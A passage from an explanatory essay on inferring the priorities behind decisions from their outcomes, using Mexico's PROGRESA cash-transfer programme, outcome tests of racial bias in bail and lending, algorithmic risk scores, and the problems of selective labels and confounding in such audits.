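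*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) begins one step earlier, using a test from the economist Sydney Afriat's work in the 1960s to check whether the decisions are consistent with maximising anything at all. Suppose a clinic buys 10 hours of physiotherapy and 2 scans in January, when it could have afforded 2 hours and 10 scans. In June it buys 2 hours and 10 scans, although January's purchase would now have cost less. No stable preferences under which more is better than less can explain both choices. If the decisions pass the test, the method produces a whole set of utility functions that fit them. Krishnamurthy considers a single best estimate unhelpful, because choices reveal only the order of the options, and any rescaling that preserves the order fits equally well. A value audit can produce a figure such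 as 2.5 only because it also assumes that benefits have known units and that welfare is a weighted sum of them.

*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) learns a reward function from three sets of clinical records on preventing septic shock and one dataset from a tutoring system. It contrasts expert decisions with cases that ended in failure, and concentrates on the points where the two differ most. This may well be a better way to learn how to treat patients, but it is less suitable for an audit, because the decisions that preceded the failures were also the hospital's. An auditor who uses them only as examples of what to avoid will recover the priorities behind just the successful part of the record.

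## What did the method find in Mexico's cash transfer programme?

The calculation needs a priority ranking and good estimates of who benefits, and PROGRESA supplied both. The Mexican government launched the programme in 1997 and paid poor families an average of 197 pesos a month, about 20 dollars at the time, if they regularly saw a doctor or attended school. About 99% of enrolled households met these conditions, and Björkegren and colleagues leave the conditions out of the analysis for simplicity.

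Within poor villages, the ranking came from the poverty score, which predicted the income-based label from characteristics such as family structure, indigenous language, occupation and housing materials. Village meetings reviewed the lists and changed a few cases.

The estimates of benefit came from a staggered launch. Of the 506 villages in the evaluation, administrators randomly chose 320 to join in summer 1998 and made the other 186 wait until 2000. In November 1999, surveyors visited households in both groups. Björkegren and colleagues use three outcomes from that survey:

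- consumption per person, in logarithms
- sick days per child aged 5 or under
- missed school days per child aged 6 to 16

Their main sample is the 7,767 households with at least one child in each age group. They estimated benefits from 6,784 potentially eligible households and extrapolated to the rest. The results were similar when they left the ineligible households out of the ranking. The weights therefore describe priorities among families with children in poor villages, not how the government weighed those families against childless couples or people in cities.

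### Who gained and who came first

On average, the programme raised consumption by 0.149 log points, or about 16%, and reduced sickness by 0.165 days per child. It had almost no effect on missed school days. The effects varied a good deal between households, and consumption rose most in indigenous households. An earlier draft of the study, *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2022), estimates that it rose by 0.146 log points more in indigenous households than in otherwise similar ones (standard error 0.027).

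The table shows how much the implied welfare weights depend on households' estimated gains. The middle column gives the weights that would explain the ranking if every household gained the same amount, and the last column gives the weights that explain it given the estimated gains. All figures are natural logarithms, so zero means no favouritism. The 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

| Characteristic | Weight if all households gained equally | Weight given the estimated gains |
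|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | 0.606 (0.581 to 0.634) | −0.174 (−0.225 to −0.042) |
| Income (log) | −0.237 (−0.252 to −0.223) | −0.190 (−0.234 to −0.138) |
| Household size (per person) | 0.116 (0.112 to 0.119) | 0.104 (0.082 to 0.118) |
| Age of household head (per year) | −0.020 (−0.021 to −0.018) | −0.016 (−0.021 to −0.010) |
| Head finished middle school | −1.007 (−1.263 to −0.850) | −0.727 (−0.944 to −0.502) |

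The score ranked indigenous households about 61 log points higher than others. If all households had gained equally, this would imply that a unit of benefit to an indigenous household counted 1.83 times as much as a unit to another household. Given the actual gains, a unit to an indigenous household counted only 0.84 times as much.

A group can rank first despite having a lower weight if it gains enough from the programme. In the fitted model, the programme's value to a household before weighting is roughly 1 plus 6.07 times its gain in log consumption, because the other two outcomes add very little. If a non-indigenous household gains 0.10 log points and an indigenous household gains 0.25, their values are 1.61 and 2.52. Multiplying the second by 0.84 gives 2.12, so the indigenous household still ranks first. Equal weights would put it further ahead than the programme's actual score did,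 so the method infers a lower weight for indigenous households. In the VoxDev article, the researchers point out that critics who saw only the ranking might wrongly accuse the programme of ethnic favouritism.

The other weights change less when the gains are included. Doubling a household's income lowers its weight by about 12%, and each additional member raises it by about 11%. A household whose head finished middle school has about half the weight of one whose head did not.

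### Did the policy defer to families?

Relative to the base value of 1, a log point of consumption has a weight of 6.07 (4.04 to 7.19), a missed school day −0.48 (−1.33 to −0.03) and a sick day −0.05 (−0.52 to 0.56). Families decide how to spend the money, so these weights measure the difference between the policy's priorities and the families' own. The weight on consumption is positive, so the policy gave it more weight than the families did.

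The evidence on children's outcomes is weaker. Björkegren and colleagues write that the intervals for schooling and sickness both include zero, but in their table the schooling interval narrowly excludes it. If the table is correct, the policy gave slightly more weight to avoiding a missed school day than parents did.

Overall, about 55% of the programme's implied value to households comes from the base value of providing the transfer, about 45% from higher consumption and less than 1% from health and schooling. The small share for health and schooling doesn't show that the policy neglected poor children, whose health and education its policy documents emphasised. The base value already includes whatever families gain from spending the money on their children.

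Björkegren and colleagues also tested two hypotheses, that the policy counted all households equally and that it deferred to households' own choices. They rejected both, with p-values of about 10⁻³¹ and 10⁻¹³. These p-values depend on the welfare model being right, so the consumption weight could still be standing in for something the model omits.

In the VoxDev article, the researchers suggest that the designers may have worried that parents spent too little on their children, and so favoured families who would spend the transfer rather than save it. The designers may also have favoured these families unintentionally. Officials fitted the score to an income label, and the families it picked out may have been the ones who most needed to spend any extra money.

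### The 2003 score and the residents' survey

In 2003, the government expanded the programme and changed the score to give older and smaller households more priority. Björkegren and colleagues calculated the weights implied by the new score, using the benefits estimated from the original experiment. They also surveyed 429 Mexican residents in 2023 about which households should receive transfers and which effects mattered most.

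The survey used price lists, in which a respondent chooses repeatedly between two households as the amount offered to one of them rises. In a 2021 version, one household would receive 600 pesos per person, while the amount for the other rose from 75 to 2,700 pesos. A respondent who switches to the second household at 450 pesos treats a peso there as worth about 1.33 pesos in the first (600 divided by 450).

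| | 1999 score | 2003 score | Residents, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Welfare weights (log)** | | | |
| Indigenous | −0.174 | 0.062 | 0.065 |
| Income (log) | −0.190 | −0.072 | −0.071 |
| Household size | 0.104 | 0.086 | 0.015 |
| Age of household head | −0.016 | −0.001 | 0.004 |
| Head finished middle school | −0.727 | −0.416 | −0.065 |
| **Impact weights** | | | |
| Consumption (log) | 6.07 | 2.23 | 4.67 |
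| Missed school day | −0.48 | −0.32 | −1.19 |
| Sick day | −0.05 | −0.01 | −0.74 |

The new score still favoured poorer households, but by less. It also made the weight on indigenous households slightly positive, with an interval of 0.005 to 0.196. The government had changed the score to help older and smaller households, but the change also altered the implied treatment of an ethnic group.

The residents' welfare weights mostly agree in direction with those of the 1999 policy but differ greatly in size, though Björkegren and colleagues describe the two as similar. The 1999 score implies that a household whose head is educated counts about half as much as others, while the residents' answers imply that it counts only about 6% less. The residents' weight on income is also too imprecise (−0.270 to 0.129) to show that they favoured the poor at all.

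Björkegren and colleagues write in the text that the policy gave indigenous households a higher weight than residents did, but their table and the VoxDev article show the reverse. On all five characteristics, the 2003 score is closer to the residents' answers than the 1999 score is.

The residents gave children's health more weight than they expected parents to give it, and more than the policy did. Björkegren and colleagues rescaled the residents' impact weights to have the same average size as those from the 1999 score, so they can be compared with the other weights only in relative terms. Relative to consumption, the residents cared far more about sick days and missed school than either score implies.

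### What would other priorities have produced?

An analyst can also start from a chosen set of weights and work out which households would come first. Björkegren and colleagues did this for five alternative sets, keeping the number of recipients the same. In the three that each give weight to only one outcome, they kept the welfare weights from the 1999 score.

| Priorities | Indigenous | Income (log) | Household size | Educated head | Log consumption | Missed school days | Sick days |
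|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual score | 0.606 | −0.237 | 0.116 | −1.007 | 4.803 | 0.169 | 0.645 |
| Residents' weights | 2.289 | −0.344 | −0.009 | −0.206 | 4.817 | 0.162 | 0.634 |
| Equal welfare weights | 1.987 | −0.183 | −0.022 | 0.054 | 4.819 | 0.169 | 0.649 |
| Only consumption | 2.372 | −0.375 | 0.042 | −0.770 | 4.819 | 0.172 | 0.651 |
| Only schooling | −0.114 | 0.303 | −0.137 | −0.532 | 4.798 | 0.146 | 0.641 |
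| Only health | −0.023 | 0.178 | −0.041 | −0.131 | 4.794 | 0.172 | 0.600 |

The first four columns of figures show who would get priority, and the last three show the expected averages across households. Counting everyone equally would have given indigenous households much more priority than they actually had. Considering only schooling would have put richer and smaller households first, which few people would expect of an anti-poverty programme.

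The text and the table are inconsistent here too. Björkegren and colleagues write that equal weights would slightly lower the priority of large households and that a health-only policy would largely preserve the priority of indigenous households, but both priorities disappear in the table.

The average outcomes differ much less than the rankings. Equal weights would have raised average consumption by about 1.6%. Putting all the weight on schooling would have reduced missed school days by about 14%, and putting it all on health would have reduced sick days by about 7%. Even these gains are probably overestimated, because the same estimates are used to choose the households and to predict the results. If some families looked especially responsive by chance, the schooling-only policy would select them, and the predicted gains would be too high. This is a particular concern for schooling because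 its average effect was close to zero.

### How firm is the result for indigenous households?

The study's conclusion about indigenous households has changed twice. In the first version, *(Machine) Learning what Policymakers Value* (2021), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight reported that the policy gave these households a higher weight. In the 2022 draft, they reported a weight 11.7% lower than that of other households. In the published abstract, they conclude only that the programme did not give indigenous households a higher weight, although the main estimate had moved further below zero.

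The 2021 result deserves less trust than the later ones. Its estimate was imprecise (0.116, with a standard error of 0.099), and it relied on a causal forest that did not use indigenous status to predict benefits. From this forest, Björkegren and colleagues concluded that indigenous households gained less than others, but their linear regression, in an appendix to the same paper, suggested that these households gained more.

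The 2021 analysis also measured consumption in pesos and covered 13,438 households, including many without children in the relevant age groups. After the researchers switched to log consumption and restricted the sample to families with children in both age groups, causal forests and linear regression both produced a lower weight for indigenous households. Still, the first version shows how an error about who benefits can reverse an audit's conclusion.

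The published study includes many checks, and most leave the results much the same. Björkegren and colleagues split consumption into food and other spending, changed the characteristics that could affect the weights, and corrected for measurement error. But several other changes make the weight on indigenous households positive:

- **Measuring consumption in pesos.** The weight turns positive, but it is still much smaller, relative to the other weights, than the ranking alone would suggest.
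- **Using only who was eligible.** Without the full ranking, the weight is again positive but smaller than the ranking suggests, and its confidence interval only just excludes zero.
- **Fixing the value of the outcome in advance.** If the auditor assumes that the policy values a single outcome, with an impact weight equal to the base value, the weight on indigenous households is positive and in most cases smaller than the ranking suggests.
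- **Leaving out consumption.** The estimated weights are close to those from the ranking alone.

The last two arise because Indigenous households gained mainly in consumption. Larger benefits can therefore explain their high rank only if consumption counts for a lot. In the earlier example, an impact weight of 6.07 gave the two households values of 1.61 and 2.52 before the welfare weight was applied. With an impact weight of 1, the values would be 1.10 and 1.25. This difference is too small to explain much of the ranking, so the welfare weight has to explain the rest.

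This makes the result depend on the base value, which is hard to estimate. In the 2022 draft, the estimated value of providing the transfer was as high as 0.47 log points of consumption, with a standard error of 3.75. In the published version, the estimate was 0.16.

The safest conclusion is that Indigenous households ranked high largely because they gained more than other households, and that the score favoured them much less than the ranking suggests. Whether it favoured them slightly, treated them equally or gave them less weight depends on choices that reasonable analysts could make differently.

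### What this means for audits with poorer data

Few auditors will have a randomised experiment, a full ranking and thousands of detailed household surveys. The check that used only eligibility is especially relevant to auditors without a ranking. About 86% of the households in the Mexican sample were eligible, so a yes-or-no record omits how most of them ranked against each other. An auditor with only that record would have reported mild favouritism towards indigenous households, the opposite of what they would have found with the full ranking.

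Where the record divides people also matters. In the 2022 draft, Björkegren and colleagues tried a yes-or-no version that split households at the median rank. The estimated weight on indigenous households was about −10 on a scale of one-percent steps, with a standard error of 61. An auditor with only that estimate could not tell whether the policy favoured indigenous households, disfavoured them or did neither.

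Missing outcomes create a more predictable error. Suppose a school gives tutoring places to pupils who speak a second language at home, because tutoring raises their test scores more than other pupils'. An auditor with attendance records but no test scores will see that these pupils get priority but not the larger gains that explain it. The auditor will probably conclude that the school favours them, and more attendance data would make that wrong conclusion more precise.

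An auditor in this position can still report how much the weights change when the calculation includes the estimated benefits. In Mexico, the weights moved in the same direction in most of the published checks, even when the sign of the final weight differed. The auditor should also repeat the calculation with other units and other values for the main outcome, and treat a group as favoured or disfavoured only if the sign stays the same.

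## How does this differ from testing an algorithm for bias?

Some research on discrimination uses nearly the same calculation as a value audit, but to answer a narrower question. A bias test checks whether a decision-maker held two groups to the same standard. It usually assumes what the standard should measure, such as profit for a lender or public safety for a court, whereas a value audit is an attempt to infer the decision-maker's goals from its decisions.

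The simplest bias test compares how often each group gets a loan or a job, after adjusting for relevant differences. The result depends heavily on the adjustments. A fair bank can look biased if it knows its applicants' savings and the analyst does not. Adjusting for too much can also hide bias. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) shows this with redlining, the practice of refusing loans in minority neighbourhoods. An analyst who adjusted for neighbourhood would find no discrimination.

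The economist Gary Becker, in work that began in 1957, suggested looking at the outcomes of decisions instead, an approach known as the outcome test. If a lender holds two groups to the same standard, the least profitable loans it makes to each should earn the same. A lender that is biased against one group turns down profitable loans to its members, so the least profitable loans it does make to them will earn more than the least profitable loans it makes to everyone else.

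### Why averages mislead

The average outcome in each group is much easier to observe than the outcome of the marginal cases, and many studies have used the average. Suppose a clinic treats everybody who would gain at least 2 months of healthy life. The treated patients in one group gain 2, 3 and 4 months, and those in another gain 2, 6 and 10. The cutoff is the same for both groups, but the averages are 3 and 6 because the second group has more patients who would gain a lot. An analyst who compared the averages might wrongly conclude that the second group had to meet a standard twice as high.

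Economists call this problem infra-marginality. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, illustrate it with a bank that lends to anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. In their example, 71% of borrowers in one group repay and 64% in the other, although the bank applies the same cutoff to both. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, found that average outcomes can be misleading in practice too. They analysed 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina with a model that estimates each group's cutoff and risk distribution together. However, their method depends on the exact form of the model, because the data alone cannot determine the cutoffs.

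Gaebler and Goel propose a simpler remedy, which is to infer discrimination only if a group both receives fewer loans and repays them more often. They prove that this inference is correct if the proportion of applicants who belong to the group either always rises or always falls as the chance of repayment rises. This condition can fail when one group's risks are much more spread out than the other's. In their counterexample, a bank applies the same cutoff to both groups but lends to 50% of one, with 62% of those borrowers repaying, and 38% of the other, with 67% repaying. The condition held approximately in data on lending, law school, bail and policing. When they applied the test to 2.8 million police stops in California, they found widespread discrimination in searches of Black and Hispanic people. The test gives only the direction of the difference in standards, so an auditor could use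 it to tell which group has the higher implied weight but not how much higher.

With ranked lists, an analyst can instead compare candidates in neighbouring positions. *An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists* (2021) points out that neighbours may still differ in quality, which can mask a small bias. The problem shrinks as lists get longer. If quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average gap between neighbours is about 0.09 with 10 candidates and 0.01 with 100.

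### Finding the marginal cases in bail decisions

Bail judges in the United States decide whether a defendant goes home or stays in jail before trial. Some courts assign cases to judges almost at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. An analyst can then compare the judges to learn about the marginal defendants. The table gives an invented example in which each judge sees 100 white and 100 Black defendants.

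| Defendants | Strict judge releases | Rearrests | Lenient judge releases | Rearrests | Rearrest rate among the extra 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60 | 12 | 70 | 16 | 40% |
| Black | 50 | 14 | 60 | 16 | 20% |

The lenient judge releases 10 more people from each group. If this judge also releases everyone the strict judge would, the extra rearrests must come from those 10. These marginal defendants are therefore twice as risky if they are white, which means the judges require Black defendants to be lower risk before releasing them. The averages suggest the opposite, because among the people the strict judge released, 20% of white defendants and 28% of Black defendants were rearrested.

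*Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, 2018) found a similar pattern in Miami and Philadelphia. In two statistical versions of this comparison, marginal white defendants were an estimated 22.2 to 23.1 percentage points more likely to be rearrested than marginal Black defendants. But a simple comparison of averages suggested, if anything, bias against white defendants.

### The simplest case of implied weights

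A marginal test on benefits is the simplest implied-weights calculation, with one outcome and two groups. At the cutoff, the weight times the benefit equals the cost of treatment. If the cost $c$ is the same for groups A and B, then

$$w_A b_A = c = w_B b_B, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{w_A}{w_B} = \frac{b_B}{b_A}$$

where $b_A$ and $b_B$ are the benefits to the marginal cases. A bias test checks only whether the ratio is 1.

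In bail decisions, the weights can be applied to defendants' freedom. Detaining someone may prevent an offence but takes away their freedom, and the judge is indifferent when the two matter equally. In the invented example, the judges detain white defendants only above a 40% risk and Black defendants above a 20% risk, so they act as if a white defendant's freedom were worth twice as much as a Black defendant's.

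The real study's headline result is a difference, so an auditor would need the two marginal risks behind it to calculate such a ratio. Risks of 60% and 37% would differ by 23 points and imply a ratio of about 1.6, while risks of 30% and 7% would also differ by 23 points but imply a ratio of more than 4.

The ratio also might not describe what the judges wanted. Arnold and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the judges overestimated the danger of releasing Black defendants. Both white and Black judges showed the bias, and it was smaller among more experienced judges. Such judges could appear to put little weight on Black defendants' freedom when they had only misjudged the risk, much as the doctors misjudged what a bed would do for Anna.

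### What if the judge also cares about something else?

*On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making* (Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy, 2020) argues that the marginal test can fail even with perfect data. The problem arises when judges consider something other than the risk of misconduct, such as whether the defendant would lose a job if detained.

Suppose a judge releases employed people with a risk of up to 40% and unemployed people with a risk of up to 20%, regardless of race. If 80% of marginal white defendants and 20% of marginal Black defendants are employed, the average risk is 36% for the marginal white defendants and 24% for the marginal Black defendants. The analyst infers racial bias from this 12-point gap, although the judge used the same rule for everyone. The gap can appear even if employment is equally common in both groups, because it depends on how many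 employed people in each group have a risk close to 40%.

Canay and colleagues show that the test can also miss real bias, or indicate bias against the wrong group. It is valid if the judge's cutoff depends only on race and not on any other characteristic the analyst cannot see. They consider this a strong restriction, since bail judges are supposed to weigh the severity of possible offences as well as their probability. Under this restriction, judges release people strictly in order of risk, so each additional release should be riskier than the last. Researchers can check this, and the estimates for Miami and Philadelphia do not appear to rise steadily.

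Hull (2021), in *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making*, defends the test with a different definition of bias, based on the outcome that judges are legally mandated to control. If marginal outcomes differ by race, the judge cannot be ranking defendants by an accurate prediction of that outcome, whatever information the judge had. The cause could be racial preference, a stereotype or the pursuit of another goal, and the test alone cannot distinguish them. By this definition, the judge who protects people's jobs fails the test, and should fail it if the law allows only misconduct to count.

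The disagreement is therefore largely about whether to question the judge's objective. A value audit would treat job loss as a second outcome and estimate an impact weight for it. That could explain the 12-point gap even if the welfare weights did not differ, but the auditor would need to know how detention affects each defendant's employment, which a bail record is unlikely to show.

### Testing an algorithm

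An algorithm automatically passes a marginal test if it applies one cutoff to a risk score that is equally accurate for every group. It can still treat equally risky people differently, which Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) set out to measure in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*. They trained a machine-learning model to predict whether New York City defendants would miss a court date or be arrested for a new crime. The model did not use race, ethnicity or gender. They set its cutoff so that it recommended release for 73% of defendants, the same proportion that judges released.

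They then compared white and Black defendants who would have behaved the same way if released. Nobody knows how detained defendants would have behaved, so they used 595,186 cases heard by 268 judges to see how misconduct rates differed between stricter and more lenient judges. They projected that trend to an imaginary judge who releases everyone, which gave an average misconduct risk of about 35% for white defendants and 44% for Black defendants.

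The model recommended release for white defendants about 8 percentage points more often than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. This is roughly three quarters of the total gap in its recommendations. The difference came mainly from defendants who would have committed misconduct. The estimates imply that the model would have released about 65% of the white defendants in this group and 49% of the Black defendants.

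*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021), a companion study of the judges themselves, found a 6.8-point racial gap in release rates, of which 4.2 points remained between defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Arnold and colleagues point out that a marginal test would miss part of this, because it cannot detect accurate statistical discrimination, which means using group differences to make correct predictions about individuals. An implied-weights calculation would miss it too, because a model that knows only a defendant's record can count everyone equally and still make more mistakes that disadvantage one group. Equal implied weights therefore don't prove that an algorithm treats equally risky people alike. The gap can sometimes be removed without losing accuracy. In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie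 and Hull, 2024), adjusting the inputs eliminated it and made the predictions more accurate.

### Who chose the objective?

Kasy and Abebe make a more basic criticism of bias tests. A common definition of fairness, predictive parity, requires the people selected from each group to have the same average merit, where merit is whatever the decision-maker wants. Suppose an employer wants workers who can do a certain job, and the employer can identify them perfectly. Everyone hired can do the job, so average merit is 100% in both groups and the hiring is fair under this definition. The definition gives no reason to ask why the employer wants those workers or why one group might have fewer of them.

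Testing for bias also leaves out inequality outside the decision. In one of Kasy and Abebe's examples, half of the population starts with an income of 1 and the other half with 0, and a job adds 1. Half of each group is qualified. With a subsidy for hiring people from the poorer group, all of them get jobs, along with the qualified people from the richer group, and everyone ends up with at least 1. This violates predictive parity because only half of the workers hired from the poorer group are qualified. If the government abolishes the subsidy, hiring satisfies predictive parity, but the unqualified people in the poorer group, a quarter of the population, have no income.

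The argument was tested in three scenarios using data from COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts. The first scenario lowered Black defendants' scores by one point and raised white defendants' by one. The second used the actual scores. The third gave the highest score to everyone who reoffended within two years and the lowest to everyone else.

| Scenario | Reoffended, among high-scoring Black / white defendants | Average jail time, Black / white (days) | Interquartile range of jail time (days) |
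|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted scores | 67% / 55% | 49.1 / 36.9 | 23.8 |
| Actual scores | 64% / 60% | 53.0 / 29.5 | 25.0 |
| Perfect prediction | 100% / 100% | 65.9 / 42.9 | 59.9 |

The gap in reoffending rates shrinks from 12 points to 4 and then to zero, so predictive parity improves at each step. Meanwhile, the racial gap in jail time grows from about 12 days to 23, and the range of jail times for the middle half of defendants more than doubles. Kasy and Abebe write that inequality between the groups rises at every step, but in their table the first step accounts for the whole increase. The second step slightly narrows the gap in jail time and mainly increases inequality among individuals.

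The jail times are predictions. They assume that scores are as good as random among defendants with the same recorded race, sex, age, criminal history and degree of charge, which Kasy and Abebe call a strong assumption. If one of two such defendants has a higher score and spends longer in jail, the calculation attributes the extra time to the score. But the judge may have detained that person because of something the data omit, such as threats to a witness. Average jail time also rises from 44 to 57 days under perfect prediction, although almost the same proportion of defendants have high scores, so the results may be sensitive to how the model predicts jail time. The exercise is better evidence that fairness and equality can conflict than of how large the conflict is in American courts.

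The choice of objective can also determine whether an algorithm passes a bias test. The triage model that ranks patients by risk of death could pass a test that used risk as the standard. A US care-management algorithm that ranked patients by predicted medical costs could look fair to a tester who accepted cost as the goal.

### When a bias test is the better tool

A bias test is preferable when the law or a clear mandate already fixes the objective. If judges may consider only the risk of misconduct, a court needs to know whether they applied that standard equally, not which weights would justify a different one. *Omitted and included variable bias in tests for disparate impact* proposes a method for cases in which decision-makers have "clear and measurable policy objectives". The analyst uses all the available information to estimate the expected value of each decision, then compares how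 often people from different groups receive that decision when its expected value is the same.

Bias tests can also work with less data. Gaebler and Goel's test needs only each group's decision rate and success rate, which a regulator can often get from a lender, while a value audit needs an estimate of what would have happened to people if the decision had gone the other way. If the regulator only wants to know whether a bank holds one group to a higher standard than another, the extra estimates would add cost and uncertainty without improving the answer.

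## What happens when the outcome without treatment is never observed?

A value audit needs an estimate of how each case would have fared if the decision had gone the other way. In Mexico, this estimate came from villages randomly chosen to receive PROGRESA later. Few deployed systems have such a comparison group. A hospital that has used a triage program for five years knows how its intensive care patients did in intensive care and how its other patients did on the ward, but not how either group would have done in the other place. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the core problem as having to evaluate a new system with data from the decision system it is meant to improve.

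A deterministic rule makes this harder. Suppose the program sends every patient with a score of 70 or more to intensive care and everyone else to the ward. An auditor who wants to know how much intensive care helps patients with a score of 85 will find no patients with that score on the ward to compare them with. This problem is called a lack of overlap. More records collected under the same rule would not fix it, because every new patient with a score of 85 would also go to intensive care.

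Human decision-makers usually leave some overlap, because two doctors may treat similar patients differently. But they may act on reasons that the record does not contain. With a fully automated rule, an auditor can avoid this problem by obtaining every input the software used, since nothing else can have influenced the decision. However, automation tends to make missing overlap more of a problem.

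### Selective labels

Data have selective labels when they record an outcome only for cases that received a particular decision. Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised the problem for machine learning in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Their main example is bail, where the judge must release a defendant for the court to learn whether they would return for a hearing. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that the problem extends well beyond criminal justice and is especially common where organisations screen people in or out.

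Medical researchers have known a version of this problem as verification bias since at least 1983. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) discusses it in connection with diagnosing heart disease from electrocardiograms. If doctors order a definitive test only for patients whose electrocardiogram looks abnormal, they will rarely discover the heart attacks that the electrocardiogram missed, so electrocardiograms will look more accurate than they are.

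A system that learns from its own decisions can make the problem worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a simple example in which a model accepts only cases with one value of a characteristic, and all of those cases turn out well. The model that best fits the resulting data is the most optimistic one allowed, regardless of how the rejected cases would have turned out.

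Estimating benefits usually requires an auditor to fill in more missing outcomes than checking predictions of risk does. A court knows the outcome of detention because a detained defendant can't miss a hearing by choice. For a patient, either the outcome with treatment or the outcome without it is always missing.

Goudsmit, Tushuizen and colleagues (2023), in *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma*, estimated how long American transplant patients would have lived without their new livers. They used the records of patients who were still waiting, divided into two-week periods. The sickest patients tend to get livers first, so those who remain on the list are healthier than those who leave it. Goudsmit and colleagues therefore gave more weight to waiting patients who resembled the ones who had left. For example, if half the patients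 at some level of illness receive a liver, each of the others counts twice. As expected, this correction made the severity score a stronger predictor of death without a transplant.

Such corrections need untreated people who resemble the treated ones, so that their outcomes can be given extra weight. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that standard adjustments often fail under selective labels even when the record contains everything that mattered to the decision. One reason is that if doctors always treat patients with a certain symptom, there are no untreated patients with that symptom to compare them with.

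### Confounding by information the auditor lacks

Confounding occurs when an auditor does not account for something that affects both the decision and the outcome. Suppose 100 patients have identical records, but a doctor sees that 50 of them look worse and sends those 50 to intensive care. On the ward, the worse-looking patients would have a 40% chance of survival and the others a 70% chance. Intensive care adds 20 percentage points for everyone. In the data, 60% of the intensive care patients and 70% of the ward patients will have survived, so intensive care appears to reduce survival by 10 points. An auditor who used that figure would find that no positive weight could justify the doctor's decisions.

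Differences between decisions that the available data cannot explain may not be random, so an auditor cannot assume that they provide overlap. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) examined unexplained bail decisions in Harris County, Texas, and checked a sample of them against hearing records and probable cause forms. Every case in the sample had one of three explanations: an error in the data or a form, charges from outside the county that the dataset did not include, or details that the judge mentioned but nobody had coded. An auditor who treated these decisions as random would have been comparing people whom the judge had good reason to treat differently, or people whose records were wrong.

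### Extrapolating to cases that nobody treats

Even with perfect records, an auditor may have to predict how much a treatment would help kinds of people who never receive it. Suppose a clinic's treatment adds 4 months of healthy life for patients with a score of 90, 3 months at 80 and 2 months at 70, and nobody below 70 gets it. Extending the straight line gives 1 month at 60 and nothing at 50. But the benefit might instead level off at 2 months, and the auditor can't tell from the clinic's records which is right.

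This matters for the weights because the upper bound on a group's weight comes from cases the rule excluded. If the clinic refuses a patient with a score of 60, the weight on that patient is at most the cost divided by 1 month if the benefit follows the line, and at most half that if the benefit levels off.

Björkegren and colleagues consider their extrapolation to ineligible Mexican households reasonable if effects vary among those households much as they do among eligible ones. Sparse data raise the same concern. Few patients with liver cancer receive a transplant at high severity scores, so Goudsmit and colleagues advise caution about their estimates of benefit at those scores.

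### How errors in the benefits change the weights

The clinic that seemed to favour group A about two to one shows how much can depend on the estimated benefits. Its marginal patients gained about 2 months in group A and about 4 in group B, which put the ratio of the weights between 1.8 and 2.22. Now suppose the auditor had overstated the benefits in group B by a factor of two. The treated patient who gained least in that group gained 2.0 months instead of 4.0, and the untreated patient who would have gained most would have gained 1.8 instead of 3.6. These are the same figures as in group A, so the ratio lies between

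$$\frac{1.8}{2.0} = 0.9 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{2.0}{1.8} \approx 1.11$$

The apparent priority for group A has disappeared, although the clinic treated exactly the same patients.

In general, if the auditor's estimates are $k_A$ times the true benefits in group A and $k_B$ times the true benefits in group B, then

$$\text{estimated ratio} = \frac{k_B}{k_A}\times\text{true ratio}$$

A proportional error that is the same for both groups therefore cancels out. If a hospital follows its patients for only a year and misses half of everybody's benefit, the relative weights are still correct. But if it misses half the benefit for younger patients only, because theirs lasts longer, their weight will appear twice as high as it is.

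Adding the same amount to everyone's benefit changes the ratio between benefits. If the auditor overstates every benefit by one month, marginal benefits of 2 and 4 months become 3 and 5, and their ratio falls from 2 to 1.67. Such errors most distort the implied weights of groups that benefit little. Understating a benefit by a quarter of a month doubles the implied weight if the true benefit is half a month, but raises it by less than 3% if the true benefit is 10 months.

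### Random and systematic errors

An error is systematic if it tends to go in one direction for some kind of case, as errors from confounding do. Random errors go either way and average out over enough cases. An auditor who compares the average benefit in two groups can therefore reduce the random error by collecting more data, but this doesn't reduce the systematic error.

But random errors still affect the weights, because the simple calculation uses the lowest benefit among treated patients and the highest among untreated ones, and random errors produce extreme values. Suppose the true values of these two benefits in group A are 2.0 and 1.8 months, and each patient's estimate may be wrong by up to half a month. The lowest estimate among the treated could be 1.5 and the highest among the untreated 2.3. The weight would then have to be at least $c/1.5$ and at most $c/2.3$, which is impossible.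 Averaging over many patients near the cutoff is safer than relying on the two most extreme ones.

In the full statistical method, random errors in the estimated benefits make them explain less of the ranking. The impact weights then tend to shrink towards zero, and the welfare weights explain more. If the estimates of gains for indigenous households in Mexico had been very noisy, they would have explained less of the households' high rank, and the audit would probably have reported favouritism towards indigenous households.

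Björkegren and colleagues checked for bias from noise in the estimated gains with a technique called simulation extrapolation, which adds more noise to the data and tracks how the estimates change. Suppose that, in a simple regression, the true weight on an outcome is 6, the true gains have a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 0.5. The regression will give a weight of 6/1.5 = 4. If the analyst raises the noise variance to 1.0, the estimate falls to 3, and at 1.5 it falls to 2.4. Fitting a curve to these estimates and extending it back to zero noise gives a figure close to 6, provided the analyst chooses the right shape of curve and knows how noisy the original data were. The correction hardly changed the Mexican estimates.
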